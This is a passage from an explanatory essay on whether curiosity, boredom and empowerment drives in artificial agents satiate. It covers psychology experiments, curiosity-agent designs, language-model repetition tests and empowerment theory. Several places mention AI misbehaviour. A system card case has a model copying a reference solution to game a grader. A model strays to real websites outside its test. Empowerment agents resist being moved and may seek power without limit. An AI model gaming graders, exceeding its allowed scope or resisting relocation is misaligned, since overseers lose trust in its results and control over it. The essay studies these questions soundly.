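*CDE* replaced counts with signals of the model's own uncertainty, and compared ways of lowering the bonus's weight during training. Lowering it in steps worked better than keeping it constant or lowering it smoothly. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that most current methods still use fixed settings, and suggests that schedules which adapt to the training might do better. A fixed schedule imitates satiation poorly, because the weight falls at step 200 regardless of how much the model has explored.

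## Can an artificial agent be bored?

When a designer lowers an agent's novelty bonus at a fixed training step, the bonus falls on schedule even if the agent still has more to learn. A bored person loses interest because their surroundings have nothing more to offer. Several researchers have tried to build agents that lose interest for the same reason, when their surroundings stop teaching them anything. How closely those agents resemble a bored person depends on what boredom does in people.

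### What boredom does in people

In 2013 the psychologist Robert Kurzban and colleagues proposed that unpleasant feelings during a task, such as effort and boredom, track the value of what the person could be doing instead. A person can concentrate on only a few things at once, so filling in a tax form means giving up other activities. The more valuable the best of those activities is, the more unpleasant the tax form feels.

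Mayank Agrawal and colleagues modeled this idea mathematically in 2022. At each moment, their agent can collect the reward from its current task, explore for something better, or stop and think over its past experience to make better decisions later. In the model, boredom signals the value of exploring and fatigue signals the value of stopping to think, and neither means that a mental resource has run low.

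A simplified example shows how such a signal would behave. Suppose a person is doing a task worth 1 unit a minute, with 20 minutes left. Looking for something else to do takes a minute and has a 1 in 10 chance of finding something worth 3 units a minute. The person loses 1 unit by searching but gains 0.1 × 2 × 19 = 3.8 on average, so the search is worthwhile and they should feel bored. With five minutes left, the expected gain is only 0.8, so the boredom should lift. It should also lift if they search several times, find nothing and lower their estimate of the odds to 1 in 50, even though the task is just as dull.

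That last prediction seems wrong, because people in empty rooms with nothing to find are often very bored. A defender of the theory could answer that these people know about better things outside the room. An experiment published in 2020 by Andriy Struk, James Danckert and colleagues supports the theory on this point. People told to sit and think were more bored in a room full of things they weren't allowed to use than in a bare one. If boredom depended only on how much was happening, the two rooms should have been equally boring.

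Seiler and Dan liken boredom to hunger and curiosity to appetite, meaning a craving for a particular food. Almost any new information relieves boredom, just as almost any food relieves hunger, but a curious person wants a specific piece of information. Because boredom can be relieved in so many ways, this would explain why bored people do such different things. Studies have linked boredom to creative work, gambling, drug use and breaking rules.

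Seiler and Dan's account also explains why both monotony and chaos can be boring. A message that repeats one letter 20 times carries no information. A message with 20 different letters in random order carries a lot in the mathematical sense, over 4 bits per letter, but a reader who finds no pattern in it learns nothing useful. Seiler and Dan argue that boredom depends on how much information a person takes in, and so on the person's attention and abilities as well as the surroundings.

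The comparison with food fails in one respect. Hunger often occurs together with a specific craving, such as one for pizza, whereas Seiler and Dan hold that nobody can be bored and curious at the same time, because boredom is unpleasant and curiosity is pleasant. But if Loewenstein is right that curiosity is a form of deprivation, it is not always pleasant.

#### Experiments on bored people

In 2016, Andra Geana and colleagues reported three experiments that varied how much useful information a task offered. People were more bored when there was little to learn, and those who were more bored explored more. The link between boredom and exploring was only a correlation, and Seiler and Dan point out that curiosity can produce the same behaviour. A patient leafing through a magazine in a waiting room may be bored with waiting or curious about a headline. Seiler and Dan recommend that researchers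 also ask participants how bored and how curious they are.

The best-known experiment is from a series that Timothy Wilson and colleagues published in *Science* in 2014. People sat alone for 15 minutes with only their thoughts and a button that gave them an electric shock. They had all felt the shock beforehand and said they would pay to avoid another. Still, 12 of the 18 men and 6 of the 24 women shocked themselves at least once, and one participant did it 190 times.

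Popular accounts often go too far by concluding that people prefer pain to their own thoughts. Kieran Fox and colleagues objected that participants across the series had, on average, rated their time alone near the middle of the enjoyment scale. The samples were also small, so the true share of men who would press the button could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 84%. The button was also the most interesting thing in the room, so some people may have pressed it to find out whether the shock was as bad as they remembered.

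Comparison groups help answer this last objection. Remco Havermans and colleagues in 2015, and Chantal Nederkoorn and colleagues in 2016, let people shock themselves while they watched a film. Those who watched a monotonous film shocked themselves more than those who watched a more interesting one. Everyone had the same shock button to be curious about, so monotony probably caused the difference.

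### Engineered boredom

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described an artificial agent with "curiosity and boredom" in 1991. The agent has two neural networks, a model and a controller. The model predicts what the agent's sensors will register after each action. The controller chooses the actions and gets a reward when the model's predictions are wrong. As the model learns to predict a situation, the reward for being there shrinks and the controller gets more reward elsewhere. Schmidhuber called this loss of interest boredom.

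This reward works badly when something stays unpredictable forever. A screen of random static always produces large errors, so the agent would keep watching it long after a person would have looked away. To fix this, Schmidhuber rewarded improvement in the model's predictions instead of the error. Later researchers call this improvement learning progress.

The table follows an agent that listens to a tune it knows, a new tune and random static. The numbers are its prediction errors.

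| Hearing | Familiar tune | New tune | Static |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 10 |

If the reward is the error, static gives the agent 40 over four hearings and the new tune gives only 15. If the reward is the fall in error, the new tune gives 4, then 2, then 1, while the familiar tune and the static give nothing. With this second reward, the agent loses interest both in what it has learned and in what it cannot learn, the two conditions Seiler and Dan identify as boring for people.

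An agent's prediction errors on static vary by chance, so a lucky guess can look like progress. Designers therefore have to average the errors over many attempts. Averaging does not help with a skill that takes long practice before any improvement shows, and an agent rewarded for progress may drop such a skill too early.

The rewards for the new tune add up to 7, the first error minus the last. The total can never exceed the first error, 8, however often the agent listens. Similarly, the animal in Keramati and Gutkin's model can never earn more from eating than its starting drive. If the agent forgets the tune while it is away, it can earn the reward again by relearning it. The limit then holds only if the designer gives forgetting a negative reward, just as the limit on eating holds only if getting hungry has a negative reward.

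#### Devaluing what is already known

Yu, Chang and Kanai (2018), in *Boredom-driven curious learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients*, designed an agent in which boredom is a separate component. They compare the design to a game between a thrower and a catcher. The thrower chooses actions and learns what each one leads to. The catcher learns to predict what happens next without knowing which action the thrower has chosen. The agent's reward is the improvement in the catcher's predictions. When the catcher can anticipate a throw, that throw is boring, and the thrower has to try a different one.

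Suppose a room has four doors, each leading to a different place. At first the catcher gives each place a probability of 0.25, so the place behind the first door is a surprise of 2 bits. As the agent keeps choosing that door, the catcher raises the place's probability to 0.5 and then to 0.8, and the surprise falls to 1 bit and then to 0.32 bits. The agent earns the size of each drop, which is 1 bit and then 0.68 bits. It can earn at most another 0.32 bits by continuing to choose the first door.

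Meanwhile the reward for using the other three doors rises. The catcher now gives each of the places behind them a probability of only 0.067, so finding one of them would be a surprise of 3.9 bits instead of 2. If the agent switches to those doors, the catcher's probability for the first door falls, and the reward for using it rises again somewhat. Unlike the standard count-based bonus, this reward can recover. It ends when the agent uses all four doors equally often and the catcher has nothing left to learn, unless the agent finds a fifth door.

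Yu and colleagues see this as a combination of homeostatic and heterostatic motivation. The catcher's learning satiates the agent's interest in each outcome, and the reward for that learning drives the agent away from whatever has become familiar. They argue that without the catcher, an agent attracted to surprising outcomes would keep treating them as new and fixate on a few.

They tested the agent in a simulated landscape with one point that pulled it in and several that pushed it away. It had 30,000 steps to gather experience and then learned from that experience alone. They ran each version 128 times and measured its error in predicting the effects of actions across the whole landscape. The error averaged 1.24% for the agent with boredom and 1.29% for one rewarded for learning progress. A model trained on evenly spread data, which no agent could have collected, had an error of 0.84%.

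The advantage over learning progress is statistically reliable but small. In a random pairing of one run from each agent, the bored agent has the lower error about 64% of the time. An agent that moved at random did far worse, at 22.1%, because the central pull captured it. But an agent that received meaningless random rewards scored 1.63%, so most of the improvement over random movement did not require boredom. The landscape contained no randomness, so the test could not show how the bored agent would handle noise. The journal version, *Boredom-Driven Curious Learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients*, adds that the calculations require a lot of computation when the agent has to track many variables.

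Other researchers model boredom as a by-product of skill. *Intrinsic motivation in cognitive architecture* describes a simulation of human thinking in which curiosity decays as the program learns. The paper follows the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi, who held that people get bored when they have practised a task so much that it no longer challenges them.

#### What the engineered versions leave out

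Schmidhuber's first agent reproduces boredom with monotony, and an agent rewarded for learning progress also reproduces boredom with noise. Yu and colleagues' agent adds a renewed interest in things it has neglected. The psychological definition of boredom also includes wanting to engage in something and being unable to, but none of these agents reproduces that, because their rewards go to zero when there is nothing left to learn.

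To reproduce the behaviour in Wilson's experiment, in which people shocked themselves, a designer would have to penalise monotony, not just leave it unrewarded. Suppose pressing a button delivers a shock, which gives the agent −2 for pain and +1 for novelty. An agent that receives zero for sitting still will not press the button, because pressing it would bring its total to −1. If each minute of monotony instead carries a penalty of 1.5, and pressing the button spares the agent that minute, it will press.

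### Language models with nothing to do

A large language model can write as though it were bored even if nobody built boredom into it. It produces each reply from the whole conversation so far, and its weights stay the same throughout. If its behaviour changes after the fiftieth identical message, the cause must be how it responds to a long, repetitive conversation.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reports its tests of a new model in a document called a system card. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes two relevant tests. In one, a user repeatedly sent only the word "hi". For roughly seven turns, the model's replies expressed confusion and remarked on the pattern. It then settled on a format, such as a serial story, fun facts or a newsletter, and made it more elaborate over 50 to 100 turns, often with a climax at a round number. One conversation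 grew into an epic about 11 animals at war with a villain called "Lord Bye-ron, the Ungreeter". Eventually the replies shrank to one or two emoji or a bare "hi".

The model often invited the user to say "hi" again. At other times it tried to get the user to send a different message and wrote about how keen it would be to answer one. Many of the stories touched on loneliness or the wish to be heard. Anthropic does not give the number of conversations, so readers cannot tell how often each of these occurred.

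Only anecdotes are available for older models, but they suggest that responses to repetition vary widely. Claude Sonnet 3.5 wrote irritable replies, warned that it would stop responding, and then answered only "[No response]". Claude Opus 3 treated the repetition as a sort of meditation. Claude Opus 4 offered a fact about each number as the count went up.

In the other test, Anthropic ran 200 conversations per model, each connecting the model to a second copy of itself for 30 turns with an instruction to act freely. In some conversations, the copies began by inventing a small task or question to pursue together, but dropped it within a few turns and then either signalled that they wanted to stop or drifted into loops. The table lists the endings for which Anthropic reports a percentage.

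| Model | Notable ending | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Streams of ecstatic affirmations and cosmic symbols | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 57% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Coherent but circular talk about being unable to end the conversation | 55% |

In one conversation, two copies of Mythos Preview wrote a sonnet together and said goodbye. One promised not to answer any further symbol, but both then kept exchanging emoji and farewells. The set-up guaranteed some of what looks like boredom here, because the copies had to produce 30 turns and had no way to leave. A conversation that reached a natural end at turn 15 still had 15 more turns to fill.

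#### Later and independent results

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, has no section on either test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, has none either, but it reports two relevant observations of the model's internal activity. Anthropic trained probes, which are simple detectors for a given concept in that activity. In one observation, the probe for "feeling bored" unexpectedly picked out a case in which the model had copied a reference solution it found in a project's history. Anthropic discusses the case as an example of gaming the grader and reports no sign that the task was monotonous.

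The other observation comes from a very long code-optimisation session. There was no mention of tiredness in the model's text, but a tool that translates internal activity into short phrases produced "I'm tired, risk of errors increases" partway through, and something similar when the model decided to stop. Anthropic warns that the tool's phrases can be fabricated, and that they show only which concepts the model associates with its situation. If the finding is real, it is closer to fatigue than to boredom in Agrawal's sense, since nothing suggests that the model was looking for something better to do.

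Independent groups have run tests similar to the self-conversation test. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had copies of the same model debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. They converted each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and style, and compared where the debates ended. Each model's debates typically ended in their own region, and the distance to the nearest other model's region was greater than the spread within it. The pattern held when the copies had neutral roles instead of opposing ones, and when the researchers repeated some of the debates.

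Anthropic reports that the ecstatic ending disappeared with the 4.5 generation of its models. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) seems to contradict this. It found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, like models from three other companies, reached a "spiritual" or symbolic phase in the first half of the dialogue and stayed there. The difference may be one of definition, because the study also counts conversations that shrink to symbols, which might include the emoji exchanges that Anthropic counts separately.

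### Imitation, repetition or a working state

One explanation for the "hi" stories is imitation. Language models learn from text containing countless people who are bored, irritated or trying to amuse themselves, and a model can reproduce any of them. *Don't Ask* (2026), a study of what models' numerical ratings of themselves measure, uses this ability to create a bored assistant by instructing a model to keep its replies minimal and use "a flat, disinterested tone". Imitation accounts well for the content of the "hi" conversations, because climaxes at round numbers and threats to stop replying are human conventions that the word "hi" does not require.

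Another explanation is that repetitive text tends to produce more repetitive text. A model continues the patterns in the conversation, including those in its own replies, so one short reply makes another more likely. *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025) reports that many exchanges between two models became repetitive without system instructions or shared memory, and that both models kept the repetition going once it started. The researchers cut off every reply at 50 tokens (word fragments), which may have affected the result.

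Repetition can also disrupt a model in ways that don't resemble boredom. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) describes what happened when the older model LLaMa-1 received the word "poem" many times. Its output shifted to "poetry" and "rhymes", then to endless repetitions of "rhyming". A small change to the model reduced such failures, so the researchers had found at least part of the mechanism, which involved nothing like a wish for variety.

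This explanation best fits the endings, both the shrinking replies to "hi" and the exchanges of single emoji. It fits the middle of the "hi" conversations less well, because the replies became more varied there although the input never changed. It could explain why the model kept going once it was continuing its own story, which was not repetitive, but not why it started one.

The remaining possibility is a functional state, an internal condition that builds up when a conversation stops supplying information and that changes what the model does. Such a state would serve some of the functions of boredom whether or not the model feels anything. As we would expect if it had such a state, the model switches after about seven turns from remarking on the pattern to creating novelty, and it also tries to get the user to send a different message. The internal evidence is weak, however, because the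 only published detection by a boredom probe came from a case with no apparent connection to monotony.

These explanations are compatible. A model could have learned from human text both how bored people write and when they switch activities, and the second would be a functional state acquired by imitation. On current evidence, repetition probably explains how the conversations end, and imitation probably explains much of what they contain. We don't yet know whether a functional state causes the switch in between, but experiments could test this.

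#### Tests that could separate them

The most informative experiment would separate repetition from lack of information, which always occur together when a user sends nothing but "hi". In one conversation, the user would send the word "next" every turn to reveal another piece of a puzzle, so the wording repeats while new information keeps arriving. In another, the user would send 60 differently worded greetings. If a functional state tracks information, the model should change the subject or try to end the conversation only in the second case. If repeated wording is the cause, it should do so only in the first.

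Researchers could also edit the transcript, keeping the 60 greetings but replacing the model's short replies with longer, varied ones, and then let the model continue. If its next replies are long again, the original replies shrank because the model was copying its earlier ones. In another test, the user could wait until the replies have shrunk, ask one real question, and then return to "hi". A full answer to the question would rule out a general breakdown, and longer replies to "hi" afterward would resemble dishabituation.

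The usual test for recovery after a pause does not work well on language models. A model does nothing between messages, so an hour's silence has no effect unless the conversation mentions it. Starting a new conversation removes the effect of earlier repetition completely and at once, much as the end of an episode restores an episodic novelty bonus.

Letting the model leave would correct the main flaw in the self-conversation test. *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (2025) describes one method. After a reply, the researchers insert a temporary message asking whether the model wants to leave, record the answer, then delete both and continue the conversation, so they can ask at every turn without earlier questions affecting later answers. But they tell the model that its answer will not affect the conversation, and they acknowledge that such reports can be unreliable. If the model used a real exit,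 such as a command that ends the conversation, that would be stronger evidence, especially if leaving had a downside for the model, as the shocks did for Wilson's participants.

To test for imitation, researchers could tell the model to play someone with endless patience. If its tone changes but it still leaves at the same point, the bored manner and the decision to leave have different causes. A more direct test than any other would be to look for an internal signal that rises as the model receives less new information, regardless of the wording or the character it is playing, and then suppress that signal. If the model then kept answering "hi" with plain greetings for a hundred turns, the signal would be doing at least part of what boredom does in people.

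## Does an empowerment-seeking agent ever have enough?

An agent designed to get bored leaves a place when it has nothing left to learn there, but an agent that seeks control has no such reason to leave, since a steering wheel is as useful on the thousandth drive as on the first. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) proposed a measure of this kind of control, which they called empowerment. They noted that people strive for money and power, that high status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and that players of the board game Othello do well to seek positions with many possible moves. In each case the individual gains more possible actions, whether or not it ever uses them.

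### Options measured in bits

Empowerment is the maximum mutual information between a sequence of n actions and the state that follows it. Mutual information measures how much, on average, observing one thing tells you about another. Suppose an agent has two buttons, one that turns a lamp red and one that turns it blue, and presses each half the time. The lamp's color shows which button the agent pressed, so it carries 1 bit of information about the action. If the lamp turns the right color only nine times in ten, the color carries 0.53 bits, and if the buttons have no effect, it carries none.

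For an agent in state s, the definition is

empowerment(s) = max I(a₁, …, aₙ; sₙ)

where a₁ to aₙ are the actions, sₙ is the state after the last of them as the agent's sensors register it, and I is the mutual information. The maximum is over all the ways in which the agent could choose its actions. An agent that always presses the red button reveals nothing through the lamp, but its empowerment is still 1 bit because it could press the other one. As *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the idea, explains, the agent only calculates how it could affect the world and does not have to do it.

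Mutual information equals the uncertainty about the final state minus whatever uncertainty remains for someone who knows the actions. In a deterministic world, the actions settle the outcome and nothing remains. The uncertainty is then greatest when every reachable state is equally likely, which gives

empowerment(s) = log₂(number of states the agent can reach in n steps)

### Out of the corner

Klyubin and colleagues put an agent on a grid where, at each step, it can move to one of four neighbouring cells or stay put. Two steps allow 25 sequences of actions, many of which end in the same cell. In the open, the sequences lead to 13 different cells, which gives an empowerment of 3.70 bits. In the corner of a walled room, they would lead to only 6, or 2.58 bits.

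Suppose the agent starts in the corner of a large room and always moves to the neighbouring cell with the highest empowerment.

| Moves made | Cells within two steps | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 2.58 |
| 1 | 8 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 11 | 3.46 |
| 3 | 12 | 3.58 |
| 4 | 13 | 3.70 |
| Any later number | 13 | 3.70 |

After four moves the agent has nowhere better to go. Its behaviour has settled, as an animal's does after a meal, but its reward has not declined. If its reward at every step equals its empowerment, it receives 3.70 on the fifth step and still receives 3.70 on the millionth. A count-based bonus of 1/√n for staying in the same cell would by then have fallen to 0.001, and an animal at its set point in Keramati and Gutkin's model would receive no reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted sum of the settled agent's future rewards is always 370.

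The difference would show if something changed. A full animal ignores a second dinner, but the settled agent will go for anything within its horizon that offers more options, however long it has stayed in place. If someone carries it back to the corner, it loses 1.12 bits per step until it gets out, so it always has a reason to avoid being moved.

A designer could instead reward the change in empowerment, counting losses as negative. Without discounting, these rewards telescope, as the rewards for eating do, so the agent gets a total of 1.12 bits for the whole journey out of the corner, however long it runs. The best place to be is the same, but the agent gets no further reward for staying there.

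The agent can stand still only because empowerment measures what it could do rather than what it does. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a variant that rewards the information the agent's actions actually carry. Standing still would earn nothing under this variant, so the agent might stay in a small area and keep switching between the many states available there. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) rewards variety in the agent's future actions and states, and its simulated agents keep moving. An agent rewarded for control or freedom can therefore either settle in one place or keep moving, depending on how its designer defines the reward.

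### Ceilings that can rise

Empowerment has two upper limits. The first depends on the agent's actions. With A possible actions at each step, n steps can carry at most n × log₂ A bits of information, which is 4.64 bits for five actions and two steps. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) measures the empowerment of a person who can react to events along the way, and the same limit holds there. The second depends on the number of distinguishable states. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) puts perfect control over N such states at log₂ N bits.

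Klyubin and colleagues also calculated empowerment in a maze of 100 cells, where the second ceiling is 6.64 bits. Cells scored between 1.58 and 3.70 bits when the agent looked two steps ahead, and between 4.50 and 6.41 when it looked ten steps ahead. An agent in the best cell could therefore reach 85 of the 100 cells in ten steps. If the agent could plan far enough ahead to cross the whole maze, every cell would score 6.64 bits and the agent would have no preference among them.

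But the ceilings depend on the agent's horizon, tools and body. On an open grid, lengthening the horizon from two steps to five raises the number of reachable cells from 13 to 61, and empowerment from 3.70 to 5.93 bits. When Klyubin and colleagues added a box that the agent could push, five-step empowerment near the box rose to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent could reach about 221 combinations of its own position and the box's. A fixed box lowered empowerment slightly by blocking the way, and a movable box that the agent could not perceive made no difference.

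In *Empowerment*, a companion paper from the same year, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv distinguished two ways of gaining empowerment. An agent can go where it has more control, or it can change its own sensors and actuators. They suggested that evolution does the second, and that a pressure towards empowerment would lead it to exploit every new channel between action and perception. If sensors take resources to maintain, the same pressure would also make a creature living in total darkness lose its eyes, unless it could produce a flash that it could see.

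Sensor quality matters most in continuous worlds. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) explains that sensor noise keeps empowerment finite there. Without noise, every tiny difference in position would count as a separate state. When the noise is already small, halving it adds roughly one bit of empowerment for each dimension the agent controls.

An agent can also gain empowerment by altering its surroundings, as agents in a simulated world did in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014). One built a bridge over lava, and later structures brought smaller gains.

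Because of the logarithm, each extra option adds less than the one before. Doubling the number of options always adds one bit, so an agent with 13 options needs 13 more for the next bit and over 13,000 in all for ten more bits. A fourteenth option is worth 0.11 bits, and a 1,301st is worth 0.001. The resemblance to satiation is limited, because some acquisitions double the number of options. Each independent on-off switch that the agent can set within its horizon doubles the number of combinations, so the fiftieth switch adds a full bit, just as the first did. The gain also never becomes negative, so if the agent gives up nothing to get extra options, it has a reason to take them however many it already has.

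### Balancing a pole without being told to

The grid results follow from counting cells. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, tested whether empowerment also produces useful behaviour in simulated machines. One was a pole attached to a motor too weak to lift it in one movement, so the agent had to swing it back and forth to build up speed. At each step, the agent chose the action that led to the state with the highest three-step empowerment. It swung the pole up and kept it balanced, though it had no instruction to do so. Its movements were close to the optimal ones, which the researchers calculated using a separate method that was given the goal.

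This is probably because a small push decides which way an upright pole falls, so different actions lead to very different futures, whereas a weak motor makes much less difference to a pole hanging straight down. The researchers add that all their machines had to avoid something like death. One was a bicycle, and once it had fallen over, every action led to the same result, so its empowerment was zero. Their agent kept the bicycle upright from a wide range of starting positions, and many of its falls were unavoidable. Klyubin and colleagues had already noted that an animal eaten by a predator also has zero empowerment.

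The agents needed more than empowerment. For a two-jointed machine that had to swing up into a handstand like a gymnast, the researchers supplied a ready-made balancing action that worked only near the handstand. They also chose the horizon, the timing and the amount of noise for each machine by trial and error. They admit that empowerment would fail if someone wanted the pole held at a slant, because the agent would still bring it upright.

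In another test, the agent had to learn how the pole moved. It behaved steadily after 3 episodes, while a standard algorithm trying to reach the goal needed between 23 and 165, depending on how finely it divided the states. The standard algorithm ended up somewhat better at the task. However, the researchers had programmed the empowerment agent to score uncertain outcomes as if they offered the greatest possible empowerment, so its early exploration came at least partly from this added rule.

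*Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes the control an agent has from the control it believes it has. An agent standing in the middle of a room may have settled there only because it doesn't know about the door. Jung and colleagues note that empowerment usually detects such gateways only within the horizon, the number of steps the agent looks ahead, so even an agent with a perfect map can miss the door. With a two-step horizon, a pushable box ten cells away adds nothing to the agent's empowerment. If a designer lengthens the horizon, the same agent may set off across the room.

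### Influencing and being influenced

More influence can have a cost. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, define an agent's plasticity as how much its observations influence its actions, which is empowerment in the opposite direction. They prove that an agent's plasticity equals the empowerment of its environment, and that the agent cannot have as much as possible of both at once. Over the same T steps,

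empowerment + plasticity ≤ T × log₂ M

where M is the number of possible actions or of possible observations, whichever is smaller. If an agent sees only whether a light is on, the limit over ten steps is 10 bits. When its actions account for 8 bits of what it sees, what it sees can account for at most 2 bits of what it does.

Abel and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the far-left room, the lever does nothing and a hidden random process switches the light, so the mouse can learn about the process but has no influence. In the far-right room, the mouse controls the light completely with the lever but learns nothing about the process, even if the process changes.

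In this theorem, empowerment measures the influence a particular agent actually exerts through its behavior, so the conflict arises when the agent uses its control. The agent standing idle in the middle of its room has 3.70 bits of potential empowerment but exerts no influence, so the theorem does not limit its learning.

Abel and colleagues suggest that agents might alternate between phases of high plasticity and high empowerment. Such an agent would take control for a while, then let the world surprise it, which seems similar to an appetite that comes and goes. But the theorem gives no reason to alternate. A mouse rewarded only for empowerment would go to the far right and stay there. To bring it back, the designer would have to reward learning as well, and the drive that rose and fell might then be the drive to learn.

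### Estimates for language-model agents

A language model browsing the web could reach too many states to list, so Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) trained neural networks to estimate how much each action reveals about what the agent will see later (*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*). They estimated "effective" empowerment, which depends on how the agent actually behaves rather than on the best it could do. In two text games small enough for the true values to be calculated, the estimates had correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with those values.

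On simulated websites, agents with higher effective empowerment tended to do better at their tasks in three of four areas, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. The fourth area, online shopping, showed no such relation, possibly because the difficulty lay in reasoning about prices. In one experiment, the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page before it could do its work. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid login details had an average estimated empowerment of 0.27 bits, compared with −0.09 for invalid ones. True empowerment cannot be negative, so the second figure gives an idea of how rough the estimates are.

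The measure also counts influence that is irrelevant to the task. The open model Qwen received a high empowerment score on one set of tasks despite performing badly, because it visited real websites outside the test in 40% of its runs. In a customer-service test, smaller models made up invalid commands, and the variety of resulting error messages raised their scores.

These results show how much influence the agents had, but not that they were seeking it, since they had tasks to do and nobody rewarded them for empowerment. An agent that logs in because its task requires it looks the same on this measure as one that collects passwords for their own sake. Researchers could tell the two apart by offering access that the task doesn't need, then checking whether the agent takes it and whether it takes less once it already has plenty.

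### A preference for a position

Empowerment in its standard form has none of the five marks of an appetite.

| Mark | Empowerment |
|---|---|
| Rises with deprivation | No: leaving the corner gains 1.12 bits after a minute there or after a year |
| Falls with consumption | No: using or enjoying an option does not lower its value |
| Recovers after a pause | Nothing has fallen, so nothing recovers |
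| Falls most for the thing just consumed | No: a favourite cell scores the same on every visit |
| Has a set point past which more is unwelcome | No: it has a ceiling, and more is never worse on the way there |

The drive for empowerment has no set point, but it isn't a typical heterostatic drive either. It doesn't push the agent away from what is familiar, so an agent may spend its whole life in one cell.

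Jung and colleagues give an example that fits better. A goalkeeper facing a penalty stands in the middle of the goal, because from there it is quickest to reach either side. The middle is the best place to stand for someone who doesn't know where the ball will go, and the goalkeeper's preference for it doesn't grow with time away or fade with time spent there. *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025) similarly describes empowerment as a proxy for preparedness.

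A robot seeking empowerment might behave as if it were hungry, but the cycle would come from its battery. Suppose each move on the open grid uses one unit of charge, staying put uses none, and the robot perceives only its position. With two or more units it can reach 13 cells in two steps, so extra charge adds no empowerment. With one unit it can reach only 5, and recharging would gain it 1.38 bits. If there is a charger in the next cell, the robot will ignore it until the battery is nearly flat, use it, then ignore it again. This resembles the suggestion by Klyubin and colleagues that seeking empowerment might turn into homeostasis in the right circumstances. However, if the same robot ran on mains power, it would have the same preference for options without going through this cycle.

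People may also care about their options. In the computer game *Little Alchemy 2*, players combine elements to make new ones, and some elements are more useful than others for further combinations. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) treats "human" as more empowering than "alien". *Collective Innovation in Groups of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that, in earlier laboratory studies, a model that sought such elements matched people's choices better than one that chose at random or tried to reduce uncertainty. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025) found that both children and adults are sensitive to how controllable things are. These studies examined what people choose. To test for satiation, researchers would have to give some players far more useful elements than they could ever combine and see whether they stopped looking for others.

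How much an empowerment-seeking agent pursues depends on whether there is a best position for it to reach. In a closed room with a fixed body and a short horizon, it stops after four moves. If it can keep acquiring tools, sensors or territory, each improvement makes others possible and it may never stop, much as Thomas Hobbes thought people never stop desiring power. The agent's preference and the formula are the same in both cases. Theorems about power-seeking address a separate question, whether agents with other goals would also tend to keep their options open.

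## Which AI drives could grow without bound?

An agent that seeks empowerment may never stop gathering tools and territory, although its reward for any one step has a ceiling. Most artificial drives are similarly bounded in one sense and unbounded in another. The table compares the rewards discussed so far with a simple fixed reward for each event, such as a point for every sale. The last column shows whether the agent can increase the supply of whatever earns the reward, since an agent that can may escape a limit that would otherwise hold.

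| Drive | Ceiling on one step | Total over a long run | Stopping point | Can the agent enlarge the supply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homeostatic reward | The present drive | Never more than the starting drive | The set point | Only if rises in the drive cost nothing |
| Count-based bonus, finite world | 1, for a first visit | No limit, but ever slower growth | None, though other rewards eventually outweigh it | No |
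| Count-based bonus, endless world | 1 | Up to 1 more at every step | None | Yes, by reaching or making new states |
| Prediction error | The largest possible error | Steady growth wherever there is noise | None near noise | Yes, by finding or making noise |
| Information gain | On average, the remaining uncertainty | On average, never more than the starting uncertainty | When nothing is left to learn | Not if the starting uncertainty is finite |
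| Learning progress | The present error | For each task, never more than the first error | When predictions stop improving | Yes, by finding new tasks, or by forgetting old ones if that costs nothing |
| Empowerment, rewarded at every step | n × log₂ A bits, for n steps and A actions | Steady growth | The best position, if there is one | Yes, with new tools, sensors or territory |
| Fixed payment per event | The payment times the events that fit into one step | Steady growth | None | Yes, by causing more events |

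The fixed payment is the most ordinary reward in the table and the least like an appetite. Suppose a program earns 1 point per sale and each of its shops makes one sale per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, each additional shop is worth 100 points to the program, whether it is the second or the hundred-and-first. A simple reward for sales can therefore be an insatiable drive, though designers who worry about such drives tend to think of curiosity or power.

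Prediction error never fades when the input is unlearnable noise. The computer scientist Laurent Orseau told the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that one of his early knowledge-seeking agents could mistake noise for information and "stare at a detuned TV screen forever" (*Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, 2013).

### A limited amount to learn

*Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) defines an agent whose only goal is to gather as much information as possible about how its world works. The agent starts with a list of hypotheses and a probability for each, and revises the probabilities by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence. It doesn't count noise as information, because once it is sure that a screen shows random static, more static does not favour any hypothesis over another.

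The limit on what this agent can gain is the entropy of its starting beliefs, which *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) describes as the expected number of bits needed to identify the environment. If the hypotheses have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

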